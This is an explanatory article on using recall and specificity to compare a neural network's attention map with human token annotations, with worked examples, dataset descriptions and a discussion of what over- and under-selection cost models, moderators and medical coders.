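# Recall and specificity as measures of how well a model's attention map matches human annotation

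## What is compared when an attention map is set against human annotation?

Researchers use recall and specificity to compare a neural network's attention map with human annotation of the same text. An attention map is a list of weights, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). To produce the annotation, people read the text and mark the tokens they think justify the answer, such as "cold" and "rude" in a negative restaurant review. Recall is the share of annotated tokens that the map also picks out, and specificity is the share of unannotated tokens that it leaves out. Both range from 0 to 1, and a map that matched the annotation exactly would score 1 on both.

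A network that labels a post as hateful outputs no reason for the label, but it does compute an attention map while producing it. If the tokens with high weights were the ones a person would give as a reason, the map could serve as an explanation for people who know nothing about neural networks. Comparing the map with human annotation is a way to check whether the tokens match.

### From scores to weights

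*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced the attention mechanism for translation. Earlier translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers). Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that this was why those networks did badly on long sentences. The new network kept a vector for every source word and computed a new weighted average of these vectors for each word of the translation.

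Text classifiers use the same design. A typical one appears in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* by Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025). A recurrent network, which processes the text word by word in both directions, produces a vector for each token. The attention layer then gives each token a score by comparing its vector with another vector, the query, which in this classifier is a summary of the whole text. (Where the input is a pair of sentences, the query for one sentence is the summary of the other.)

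A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If "soup", "was" and "cold" have scores of 1, 0 and 2, their weights are about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The layer then multiplies each token's vector by its weight and adds up the products, and the rest of the network computes its answer from that sum.

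Softmax makes every attention weight positive and makes the weights sum to one. A token can therefore gain weight only if others lose it, and the average weight depends on the length of the text. It is 0.1 in a text of ten tokens and 0.005 in a text of two hundred.

The weights in an attention map apply to vectors that already carry information from the surrounding words, so a high weight on "cold" may partly reflect "soup". In *ERASER*, a benchmark of texts with human annotation, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) suspect that this mixing is one reason why attention weights often explain predictions poorly. Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, also run many attention computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. BERT, a much-studied transformer, has 144 heads, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.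 An experimenter therefore has to choose or combine heads to get a single map to compare with the human annotation.

### Reading the weights as an explanation

Researchers have read attention weights as reasons for a model's output since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their weights as a grid of grey squares and took the brighter squares to mark the source words that were "considered more important" for each translated word. The pattern matched what a bilingual reader would expect. When the network translated "European Economic Area" into French, for example, the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", two words further along. Kadem and Zheng attribute much of the later enthusiasm to this resemblance between attention maps and the way people read. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) still treats the tokens with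 the highest attention as the model's "rationale" for its decision.

Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the attention weights in recurrent networks with two other measures of a word's importance, including how much the output changes when the word is removed. The correlations averaged below 0.5 on every data set. They also replaced the learned weights with very different ones and often got the same prediction. In one negative film review, the weight moved from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected that no trained network had produced the substitute weights. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. The answer may depend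 on the task. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), includes a study in which altering the weights substantially reduced performance when the input was a pair of texts, but not when a recurrent network classified a single text. More recently, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reported that a plain average over heads is unreliable, but that a learned combination of heads performs as well as methods that delete many parts of the input and measure the effect. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% in four small language models. The change had no effect in two of them and produced no net gain in the others. On this evidence, a raw attention map is at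 best a hypothesis about what the network used, and it still has to be confirmed by an experiment on the network. Kadem and Zheng reach a similar conclusion.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

That dispute concerns only one of the things people want from an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a sensible-looking explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

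Comparing an attention map with human annotation measures plausibility, which is how convincing the map is to a reader. Annotators mark the tokens they think support the answer, without knowing anything about the network. The same marks are used for every network later tested on the text, so they cannot contain information about what a particular network computed. DeYoung and colleagues state that agreement with human annotation assesses plausibility and does not establish that the model relied on those tokens. The comparison measures even plausibility only indirectly, because readers are not asked whether the map is convincing.

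Some researchers nevertheless prefer to measure agreement with people. *Learning to Explain* (2026) argues that this is the more principled standard where human understanding matters most, because tests of faithfulness usually delete words and so feed the network unnatural text. That criticism is fair, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. But the difficulty of measuring faithfulness does not justify using agreement with people as a substitute.

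### Marks and weights

An annotator records a yes or a no for each token in a text. Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020), in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, call this record a human attention map, but it differs in kind from a model's attention map. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues call the two "conceptually of different nature". Each word an annotator marks counts in full, whether they mark two words or forty. A model's attention weights must sum to one, so the more words share the attention, the smaller their average weight. If an annotator marks ten words and the model spreads all of its attention evenly over exactly those ten, each has a weight of only 0.1. If the annotator had marked one word, the same perfect agreement would give that word a weight of 1.

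Either the attention weights or the human marks must be converted before the two can be compared. For recall and specificity, the experimenter converts the weights, usually by rescaling them, setting a cut-off and counting every token above it as selected. The conversion can also go the other way. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) averaged the yes-or-no marks of several annotators and applied softmax to the averages to produce something like an attention map for use in training.

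### Three corpora

Much of the work comparing attention maps with human annotation uses three collections of English text, all annotated by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Other studies use experts. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026), for example, compares attention with expert annotations.

The largest dataset is e-SNLI (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, *e-SNLI*, 2018), which has about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, a premise in which an adult holds a stick contradicts a hypothesis in which the adult walks away empty-handed. The 6,325 workers saw the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential to it and then wrote a short explanation.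 Each training pair has one annotation, and each validation or test pair has three. Workers highlighted about 18% of the words, according to *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025).

The same corpus shows how an attention map can be faithful without being plausible. Some words in the hypothesis give away the label; "nobody" and "sleeping", for instance, appear mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premise. Camburu and colleagues cite a classifier that never received the premise and still got 67% of the labels right. A faithful map of such a classifier would highlight these words, which would seem a strange reason for the label to a person who had read both sentences. The map would agree poorly with the human annotation because it accurately showed what the classifier had used.

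HateXplain contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the label. Mathew and colleagues excluded from their analysis the 919 posts on which all three disagreed. Only the hateful and offensive posts have annotated tokens, because the annotation marks the words that justify those labels. Two or three workers highlighted tokens in each of these posts, marking about 5.5 on average. The average post in the whole collection has 23.4 tokens, so the annotated share is a little under a quarter if the hateful and offensive posts are about as long as the rest.

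For Yelp-HAT, Sen and colleagues had three workers judge each of 5,000 Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative and highlight the words that indicated the sentiment. This produced 15,000 human maps. The workers had not written the reviews and did not always highlight the same words. They marked a smaller share of longer reviews, averaging 10 to 12 words (20–24%) in 50-word reviews and 25 to 27 words (about 13%) in 200-word reviews. Some later work uses only part of the collection, such as the 3,482 reviews used by Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues.

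### Why two rates

With a cut-off in place, a map can over-select, by picking out tokens that the annotators left unmarked, or under-select, by missing tokens that they marked. For example, in a review of 20 tokens with 4 annotated, one map might select all 4 plus 3 others, while another selects only 1 annotated token. Each map differs from the annotation on 3 tokens and agrees with it on 17, so a score that counts agreements gives them the same score. But a reader is unlikely to consider them equally good, because the first map includes the whole reason along with some extra tokens, while the second leaves out most of the reason.

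Recall and specificity measure the two faults separately. The wide map has perfect recall but loses some specificity, while the narrow map has perfect specificity but loses some recall. Neither rate is very useful alone, since a map that selects every token has perfect recall and a map that selects none has perfect specificity.

Research with human judges has similarly distinguished between maps that under-select and maps that over-select. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment by Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) in which people chose the better of two heat maps on several criteria. These included completeness, meaning that the map highlights all the words the prediction requires, and correctness, meaning that it highlights only the important words.

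A single figure is still useful, especially for ranking many maps at once. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues use a main score that summarises the match over all possible cut-offs, and they also report recall and specificity at one cut-off "for further insights". These two measures matter to anyone who wants to improve a map. Training that concentrates the weights on fewer tokens may help a network whose map selects too many, but it is likely to harm one whose map already leaves out most of what people marked.

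## How are recall and specificity computed from an attention map?

To compute recall and specificity for a text, an experimenter first gives every word one attention weight and one human mark. The experimenter then rescales the weights, applies a cut-off, sorts the words into four groups and calculates both rates from the group counts. Almost every step involves a choice, so two experimenters with the same network and annotation can report different figures.

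An invented restaurant review reads, "The rude waiter brought us cold and salty soup." It has ten tokens, counting the full stop. The annotators marked "rude", "cold" and "salty" as the reasons for a negative label.

### One weight and one mark for each word

The human marks often come from several people who disagree, so researchers usually combine them by vote. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, a token counts as annotated if at least half of the people who highlighted anything in that text marked it. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, also set the threshold at one half. An "at least half" rule is stricter for some texts than for others, because two of three annotators have to agree, but when there are only two annotators, every token that either person highlighted counts. HateXplain contains posts of both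 kinds.

Attention weights take more preparation in a transformer than in a recurrent classifier. Even within one head, every token has its own set of weights over all the tokens, so the experimenter has to reduce these sets to a single list. Muscato and colleagues either used only the weights of a special marker at the start of the input or averaged the weights from all tokens. Averaging worked better on HateXplain, but the marker's weights worked better on a similar collection of Portuguese Instagram comments, so neither is a safe default.

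Transformers also break many words into pieces. In an example from *More Than Words* (2021), "ailments" becomes "ai", "lm" and "ents". People mark whole words, so the experimenter has to merge the pieces' weights into one. *Learning to Explain*, *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) and *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) use the maximum. *More Than Words* uses the average, and *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing* (2020) uses the sum.

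The method of combining a word's pieces can decide whether the map selects the word. If the pieces of "ailments" had weights of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.06, the word's weight would be 0.10 by the maximum, 0.06 by the average and 0.18 by the sum. With a cut-off at 0.165, only the sum would select it. Summing favours words that break into many pieces, though it keeps the total weight of the text at one. Averaging has the opposite effect, because each unimportant piece lowers the weight of a word with one important piece. An experimenter could also leave the pieces separate and give each its word's annotation, but then missing "ailments" would count as three misses instead of one.

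Nguyen and colleagues had to exclude 15 Yelp-HAT reviews for faults such as an annotation that did not match the number of tokens, even though their recurrent networks read whole words.

### Rescaling and the cut-off

Attention weights shrink as texts get longer, so a fixed cut-off on the raw weights would treat long and short texts differently. A fixed cut-off can also be too strict. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024) examined a cut-off of 0.3 that earlier studies had used to compare code models' attention with the syntax of the code. Few syntactic relations had weights above 0.3, so recall was very low. In the restaurant review, no weight is above 0.30.

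Nguyen and colleagues therefore apply min-max scaling to each map before the cut-off:

rescaled weight = (weight − smallest weight) / (largest weight − smallest weight)

Rescaling sets the smallest weight in a text to 0 and the largest to 1, whatever the text's length. In the review, the weights run from 0.03 to 0.30, so the weight of "brought", 0.18, becomes (0.18 − 0.03) / (0.30 − 0.03), or about 0.56. Nguyen and colleagues then use a cut-off of 0.5, which is halfway between the smallest and largest raw weights. In this review the halfway point is 0.165, and the weights of "rude", "brought" and "cold" are above it.

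The largest weight becomes 1 and the smallest becomes 0, so the map selects at least one token and leaves at least one out. But if all the weights are equal, as in any text of one token, the formula divides by zero, and the experimenter needs a separate rule.

Nguyen and colleagues write that they chose 0.5 "following the ERASER benchmark", but in ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues use 0.5 to decide whether two spans (runs of neighbouring tokens) match, not as a cut-off for token weights. They divide the number of tokens the spans share by the number they cover together, and count a result above 0.5 as a match. If annotators marked "cold and salty" and a model selected "cold and", the result would be 2/3, a match. EvalxNLP's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of a toolkit for testing explanations, uses 0.5 for overlap in much the same way.

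For continuous weights, DeYoung and colleagues measure agreement over all cut-offs. For their faithfulness tests, which need a definite selection, they take a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens, equal to the average length of the human annotation in that data set. They measure recall on individual tokens for models that select tokens outright, but they do not measure specificity.

*Learning to Explain* applies a cut-off of 0.5 to individual tokens, but its scores come from a network trained to estimate the probability that a token is important. A score above 0.5 therefore means that the token is more likely important than not. A min-max score of 0.5 marks the midpoint between the lowest and highest weights in one text, so it has no such interpretation as a probability. The cut-off used by Nguyen and colleagues is a workable convention, but the benchmark they cite doesn't support it.

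### The four outcomes

Each token now belongs to one of four groups:

- A true positive (TP) is an annotated token that the map selects.
- A false negative (FN) is an annotated token that it leaves out.
- A false positive (FP) is an unannotated token that it selects.
- A true negative (TN) is an unannotated token that it leaves out.

| Token | Weight | Rescaled | Selected | Annotated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
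| 1 The | 0.04 | 0.04 | no | no | TN |
| 2 rude | 0.22 | 0.70 | yes | yes | TP |
| 3 waiter | 0.06 | 0.11 | no | no | TN |
| 4 brought | 0.18 | 0.56 | yes | no | FP |
| 5 us | 0.05 | 0.07 | no | no | TN |
| 6 cold | 0.30 | 1.00 | yes | yes | TP |
| 7 and | 0.03 | 0.00 | no | no | TN |
| 8 salty | 0.05 | 0.07 | no | yes | FN |
| 9 soup | 0.04 | 0.04 | no | no | TN |
| 10 full stop | 0.03 | 0.00 | no | no | TN |

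The two rates follow from the counts:

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3, or about 0.67

specificity = TN / (TN + FP) = 6 / (6 + 1) = 6/7, or about 0.86

Recall is computed only from the three annotated tokens, and specificity only from the other seven. Some papers report the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), instead of specificity. It equals one minus specificity, which is 1/7 in this example.

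### Pooling or averaging

A study with thousands of texts usually reports one figure for each rate. The experimenter can pool the tokens, adding up the four counts over all texts and computing each rate from the totals, or can compute the rates for each text and average them. Suppose the data set contains the ten-token review and a 40-token review with 10 annotated tokens. In the longer review, the map selects 2 annotated and 3 unannotated tokens.

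| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short review | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Long review | 2 | 8 | 3 | 27 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Pooled | 4 | 9 | 4 | 33 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Averaged | | | | | 0.43 | 0.88 |

Recall for the same two maps is 0.31 with pooling and 0.43 with averaging across reviews. Pooling gives more weight to the long review, which has ten of the thirteen annotated tokens and low recall. Specificity hardly changes because it is similar for both reviews.

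Pooling also weights each text by its number of annotated tokens for recall and by its number of unannotated tokens for specificity. In Yelp-HAT, where annotators marked a smaller share of the words in longer reviews, a 200-word review would count a little over twice as much as a 50-word one towards pooled recall, but about four and a half times as much towards pooled specificity.

Averaging per-text scores seems the better choice for a study of plausibility, since a reader sees the explanation of one text at a time. But the average is noisy, because recall can only be 0 or 1 in a text with a single annotated token, and that text counts as much as a text with thirty.

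*Learning to Explain* uses pooling, while EvalxNLP uses averaging. The software library ferret, which is for comparing explanation methods, computes both and uses the average by default. Nguyen and colleagues do not say in their paper which they used.

### Tokens that nobody would mark

Annotators rarely have a reason to mark a full stop. If the map leaves it out too, it counts as a true negative and raises specificity. Excluding the full stop lowers the example's specificity from 6/7 (0.86) to 5/6 (0.83) and leaves recall unchanged.

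The effect can be much larger in a transformer, because its input contains tokens that are not part of the text. Software often adds empty positions to short inputs to make all inputs the same length. If an experimenter padded the review to 128 positions and forgot to exclude the 118 empty ones, specificity would be 124/125, or 0.99, even though the map would be no better than before.

Special markers can also lower recall by distorting the scaling. Suppose the marker at the start of the review took 0.60 of the attention and the ten tokens shared the remaining 0.40 in the same proportions as before. The largest weight on a word would be 0.12, and the halfway point between the smallest and largest weights would be 0.306. The map would select only the marker, so recall would be 0. If the experimenter removed the marker before rescaling, recall would return to 2/3 and specificity to 6/7, because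 min-max scaling gives the same result when all weights shrink by the same factor. Experimenters should therefore remove special markers before scaling, not just from the final count. ferret has an option to drop the first and last positions of the input, where these markers usually are.

### When a rate has no value

Recall is undefined for a text with no annotated tokens, because its denominator is zero. Such texts are common. The normal posts in HateXplain have no annotation, and DeYoung and colleagues note that e-SNLI annotators could highlight words only in the hypothesis when the label was neutral. The network that Nguyen and colleagues used for sentence pairs produces separate maps for the premise and hypothesis. If these maps are scored separately, recall is undefined for the premise of a neutral pair. The experimenter can avoid this by combining the two sentences before counting.

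Chiang and Lee rejected any annotation with no marked words. On one data set, about 17% of the annotations from their least strictly selected workers were empty. Even with this rule, recall can be undefined after a majority vote, because no word has a majority if three annotators each mark a different one.

Specificity is undefined when every token is annotated, which could happen with a very short review such as "Absolutely terrible". Muscato and colleagues also trained some models on a version of the annotation that marks all tokens, and specificity is undefined for any map compared with that version.

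Pooling avoids most of these cases. A text without annotation adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of recall, and all its tokens count toward specificity. An evaluation script for extracted answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, likewise counts every prediction as a false positive when the reference is empty. The choice of texts still matters, because adding the normal posts of HateXplain to a pooled score could change specificity a good deal, but not recall. *Learning to Explain* uses only the hateful and offensive posts.

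Recall is undefined for a text with no annotated tokens, so averaging it over texts requires an explicit rule for these cases. The ferret code divides by the number of annotated tokens without checking for zero. In NumPy, the numerical library it uses, zero divided by zero gives "not a number", and one such value makes the whole average "not a number". Setting the missing recall to 1 would avoid the error but could badly inflate the average. If half the texts had no annotation and the map had a recall of 0.4 on the rest, the average would be 0.7. It is better to leave these texts out of the average for recall, keep them for specificity, and report how many there were.

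### Exchanging the positive class

The formulas treat annotated tokens, which the map is supposed to find, as the positive class, but the arithmetic doesn't require this. An experimenter could instead make the unannotated tokens positive and count a token as "found" when the map leaves it out. True positives would then become true negatives, and false positives would become false negatives. This would swap the values of the two measures, giving the review a recall of 6/7 and a specificity of 2/3. A reader who sees only the figures cannot tell which class was treated as positive.

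Nguyen and colleagues may have swapped recall and specificity. They report that regularization, a training penalty that concentrates attention on fewer tokens, raised recall and lowered specificity, and they attribute the drop in specificity to "more false negatives". Under the definitions above, false negatives lower recall and don't affect specificity. A map that drops tokens should also tend to lose recall and gain specificity, the reverse of what they report. Treating unannotated tokens as the positive class would swap the two measures and explain the direction of the changes. It would not explain the remark about false negatives, because an annotated token that the map drops would then be a false positive. That remark may be a wording error. The paper prints no formulas, so answering the question requires checking the released code.

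### What a paper has to state

To reproduce a paper's recall and specificity, a reader needs the formulas, the class treated as positive, the scaling method and the cut-off, including how a token exactly at the cut-off is classified. The paper should also state whether the rates are pooled or averaged, which texts were left out and how undefined rates were handled. For a transformer, it should also specify the layer, the heads, the set of weights, the rule for merging word pieces and when special markers were removed.

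A paper should also state how many people marked each text and how their marks were combined. Chiang and Lee argue that it should include the full instructions and how the workers were selected. They reviewed the seven data sets in ERASER and found none that documented both.

If the four counts (TP, FP, TN and FN) were published for every text, readers could pool the counts or average the per-text scores, exclude texts without annotation, and check which class was positive by comparing TP + FN with the number of tokens people had marked.

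## What do the two numbers reveal about selecting too much or too little?

Low recall is a sign of under-selection, and low specificity is a sign of over-selection. A map can show both at once. The table gives eight ways of selecting tokens from a 20-token text in which 4 tokens are annotated, so the annotated share π is 0.2.

| Selection | Tokens selected | Recall | Specificity | Recall + specificity − 1 |
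|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All 4 annotated, 8 others | 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 annotated, no others | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 annotated, no others | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 annotated, 2 others | 4 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| No annotated, 4 others | 4 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 at random, on average | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

A map that selects four tokens, none of them annotated, has a specificity of 0.75 because it leaves out 12 of the 16 unannotated tokens. A map that selects all four annotated tokens and four unannotated ones has the same specificity, so specificity doesn't measure how many of the annotated tokens a map finds.

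The map with two annotated tokens and two others selects as many tokens as the annotators did, yet it both under-selects and over-selects. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for attention in a network that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital records. Recall was about 38%, and precision, the share of selected tokens that are annotated, was about 36%. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of selected tokens for each annotated one, here about 1.05, so the network selected about as many tokens as the annotators did, but most of the tokens it selected were not annotated.

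### How much a map selects

A reader who knows recall, specificity and the annotated share can work out how much of the text a map selects:

share selected = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

The first product is the fraction of all tokens that are true positives, and the second is the fraction that are false positives. For the map that selects 12 tokens, the sum is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is 12 out of 20. The formula is exact for a single text and for pooled rates, but only approximate for rates averaged over texts, because the annotated share varies between texts.

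Comparing the share of tokens a map selects with π, the annotated share, helps show whether the map selects too few tokens or the wrong ones. Suppose a study reports a recall of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.6, with π at 0.2. The share selected is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42, more than twice the annotated share. The map still misses half of the annotated tokens because it gives high weights to the wrong tokens, not because it selects too few.

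If a map selects exactly as many tokens as the annotators did, it selects one unannotated token for every annotated token it misses. For a given π, specificity then depends only on recall, and when π is 0.2 it cannot fall below 0.75.

More generally, once the share of text selected is fixed, either rate determines the other. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) uses a fixed share to study software that shortens documents before a language model reads them, often discarding 80% of the text. Its measure is the fraction of sentences highlighted by web readers that the software keeps, which is recall for sentences. The paper calls the raw figure uninformative because a sentence's position and length can affect it. An attention map could likewise beat random selection just by favouring the part of a text where annotators tend to mark words.

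### Adding the two rates

The last column of the table is Youden's index, named after the statistician William Youden:

Youden's index = recall + specificity − 1

The index is 1 for a perfect map and −1 for a map that selects every unannotated token and nothing else. It is 0 for a map that selects everything or nothing, and random selection also gives 0 on average. If every token has the same chance q of selection, the expected recall is q and the expected specificity is 1 − q, so the two always add up to 1. Selecting more or less text therefore does not by itself raise the index.

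That holds only on average, and the index for a single short text can be misleading. A random map that selects 4 of 20 tokens has about a one-in-six chance of including at least two of the annotated tokens, which gives an index of 0.375 or more.

Youden's index doesn't show whether a map selects too much or too little. The map with all four annotated tokens and eight others has an index of 0.5, and so does the map with two annotated tokens and no others. The index also stays the same if an experimenter swaps the positive and negative classes, which makes it robust to that mistake but confirms that it doesn't distinguish between the two errors.

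The index also weights the two kinds of error differently. In the 20-token text, missing an annotated token lowers recall by 1/4, while selecting an unannotated one lowers specificity by 1/16, so one omission counts as much as four additions. The general ratio is (1 − π)/π, which is about 4.6 for e-SNLI, where workers highlighted 18% of the words, and about 6.7 for 200-word reviews in Yelp-HAT. This ratio depends only on π, the share of tokens annotated, and not on how harmful each error is. Someone who thinks an omission is only twice as bad as an addition should prefer the map with two correct tokens, while someone who thinks it is ten times as bad should prefer the map with twelve tokens.

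### What the two errors cost a model

*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) measured how selecting too much or too little text affects the accuracy of BERT, a model released in 2018. Its main data set was MultiRC, in which a model reads a passage, a question and a proposed answer and decides whether the answer is true. Annotators had marked the two to four sentences needed to decide. BERT, trained on full passages, was right 68% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it received only the marked sentences, presumably because the rest of the passage had caused some of its errors.

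The experimenters then altered the annotation at random, either removing annotated tokens or adding irrelevant ones. Removing 40% of the annotated tokens lowers recall to 0.6, and at about that point the annotation lost its advantage over the full passage. Adding the same number of irrelevant tokens did much less harm, so the experimenters concluded that omissions were significantly worse than additions.

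This comparison is token for token, but the same number of tokens changes recall much more than specificity. A MultiRC text has 336 tokens on average, 52 of them annotated. Dropping 40% of the annotation removes about 21 tokens and lowers recall by 0.4, while adding 21 tokens lowers specificity by only about 0.07. The experiment therefore supports the claim that missing a token is worse than including an extra one, but not that a point of recall matters more than a point of specificity.

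The result also depended on the quality of the annotation. For 74% of the passages, BERT answered correctly from the annotated text alone, and the advantage lasted until about half of the tokens were dropped. For the other 26%, BERT answered incorrectly from the annotated text alone, and dropping tokens helped about as much as adding them.

Carton, Kanoria and Tan put the required recall above 90% on two other data sets, FEVER (in which a model checks a claim against a Wikipedia passage) and e-SNLI. These thresholds need careful reading because even the complete annotation gave BERT no advantage over the full text on either data set. Accuracy was 89% with the annotation alone and 90% with the full text on FEVER, and 74% against 90% on e-SNLI. The thresholds come only from texts where the annotation alone was enough for a right answer. Accuracy on those texts fell below the full-text level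 after a loss of about 10% of the annotated tokens on FEVER and 3–4% on e-SNLI.

Part of the asymmetry might come from the method. BERT had learned from complete texts, so a text with most of its words removed was unfamiliar, and adding words made it more familiar. A repeat of the test controlled for this by using a model trained on both complete and reduced texts. Omissions still did more harm on MultiRC and FEVER, but additions did more harm on e-SNLI. The retrained model had reached nearly 100% accuracy on the unaltered e-SNLI annotation, probably because annotators followed different instructions for each label, so their choice of words revealed the label. Added words may have obscured that clue. If so, the reversal is weak evidence about ordinary reading, but it still shows that omissions don't always do more harm.

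Carton, Kanoria and Tan also trained networks that first select tokens and then answer, some of them with a heavier penalty for missing an annotated token. The heavier penalty was associated with higher accuracy on MultiRC and FEVER and had no clear effect on e-SNLI. On MultiRC, the best network had a recall of 0.78, against 0.53 for one trained in the ordinary way, and slightly higher precision. Its specificity, estimated from the average text lengths, was roughly 0.82 against 0.86, so recall rose a lot while specificity fell only a little. Accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. The improvement can't all be attributed to the penalty, because the best network also selected whole sentences and could still see the text it had not selected.

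### What the two errors cost a reader

BERT could not use the dropped words, but a person looking at a highlighted text can still read the rest. An omission should therefore be less of a problem for a careful reader than it was for BERT, and about as much of a problem for a reader who skips everything unhighlighted.

*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) came close to testing this. The researchers asked 1,337 online workers to classify abstracts and product reviews, and varied how many of the texts had useful highlights. Useful highlights saved time without significantly improving accuracy. In a follow-up with more abstracts per page, the median decision took 13 seconds when most highlights were useful and 23 seconds when there were none.

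Some poor highlights did more harm than others. On one set of abstracts, the workers' combined answers had an F1 score (an average of precision and recall, up to 1) of 0.72 without highlights, 0.68–0.70 with uninformative highlights, and 0.18–0.55 with highlights that pointed towards a wrong answer. Uninformative highlights are both omissions and additions, since they mark irrelevant words and leave the relevant ones unmarked, yet the workers scored only slightly lower with them. The groups contained different abstracts, so the exact gaps are unreliable. But the pattern suggests that the harm of an addition depends heavily on which words it adds, whereas specificity counts every unannotated token the same. *HoT* (2025) likewise found that highlights helped people check language models' answers faster but made them more inclined to believe those answers, right or wrong.

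#### Content moderation

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, argue that in content moderation, selecting too little text is worse than selecting too much. A moderator who sees only one of several insults gets a partial picture of the post, and an author who is shown only that insult as the reason for removal may conclude that the others were acceptable. In the paper's annotated data, 29% of the comments with a personal attack contained more than one.

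One way to reduce omissions is to train a second network to detect attacks in the words the first left out, and to penalise the first whenever the second succeeds. In one experiment, this raised recall from 0.49 to 0.58, while precision stayed at 0.48.

One of the simpler models, which picked out individual words by their weight in a classifier, clearly selected too little. Its precision was 0.62 and its recall 0.12, so it selected only about a fifth as many tokens as the annotators. But annotators tended to mark whole phrases, and the model hit at least one word in 70% of the attacking phrases. A moderator who only has to find an attack might manage with a single insulting word from it, but the person who wrote the post would learn nothing about the 30% of phrases that the model missed entirely. Token-level recall doesn't distinguish missing part of a phrase from missing all of it, although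 the first is usually much less serious.

Carton, Mei and Resnick acknowledged that only experiments with people could show whether high-recall explanations are best for moderators. Later studies have tested whether explanations help, but not whether selecting too much is worse than selecting too little. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) had 25 Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 posts and found that structured explanations made them faster. In *Needling Through the Threads* (2025), three moderators said that highlighting helped them catch content they might have missed. This gives some reason to worry about omissions, because moderators who rely on highlights to find problems are more likely to miss what isn't highlighted.

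#### Medical coding

Medical coders read a patient's records and assign standard codes for billing and statistics. Software can suggest codes, but the coder still has to find the evidence for each one, often in thousands of words. In *MKE-Coder* (2025), coders rated the evidence that a system supplied for its suggested codes. If the evidence fully supported a code, the coder could skip the rest of the record. Otherwise the coder had to review the whole record or look for other sources. Evidence that lacks even one essential piece may therefore save the coder no time.

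Many omissions are harmless, however, because records often repeat the same information. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) studied MDACE, a collection of hospital records in which one team of coders marked enough evidence to justify each code and another marked all the evidence. The second team marked nearly three times as many passages per document. If a record mentions hypertension four times and a map selects one mention, the map's recall could be 1 against the first kind of annotation and 0.25 against the second. If the map selects all four, three count as errors under the first kind of annotation, though they would hardly mislead a coder.

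Beckh and colleagues assume that it is often enough to direct a coder to the right part of the text. They therefore count a "proximate match" when the model selects at least one token in every annotated passage and its other selected tokens lie within ten tokens of the evidence. By this reasoning, an extra word matters little if it is beside the evidence but wastes the coder's time if it is on another page. They also found that the models were more likely to get a code wrong when they extracted fewer words as evidence. Selecting far too few words may therefore be a sign that the code is wrong, as well as a fault in the explanation.

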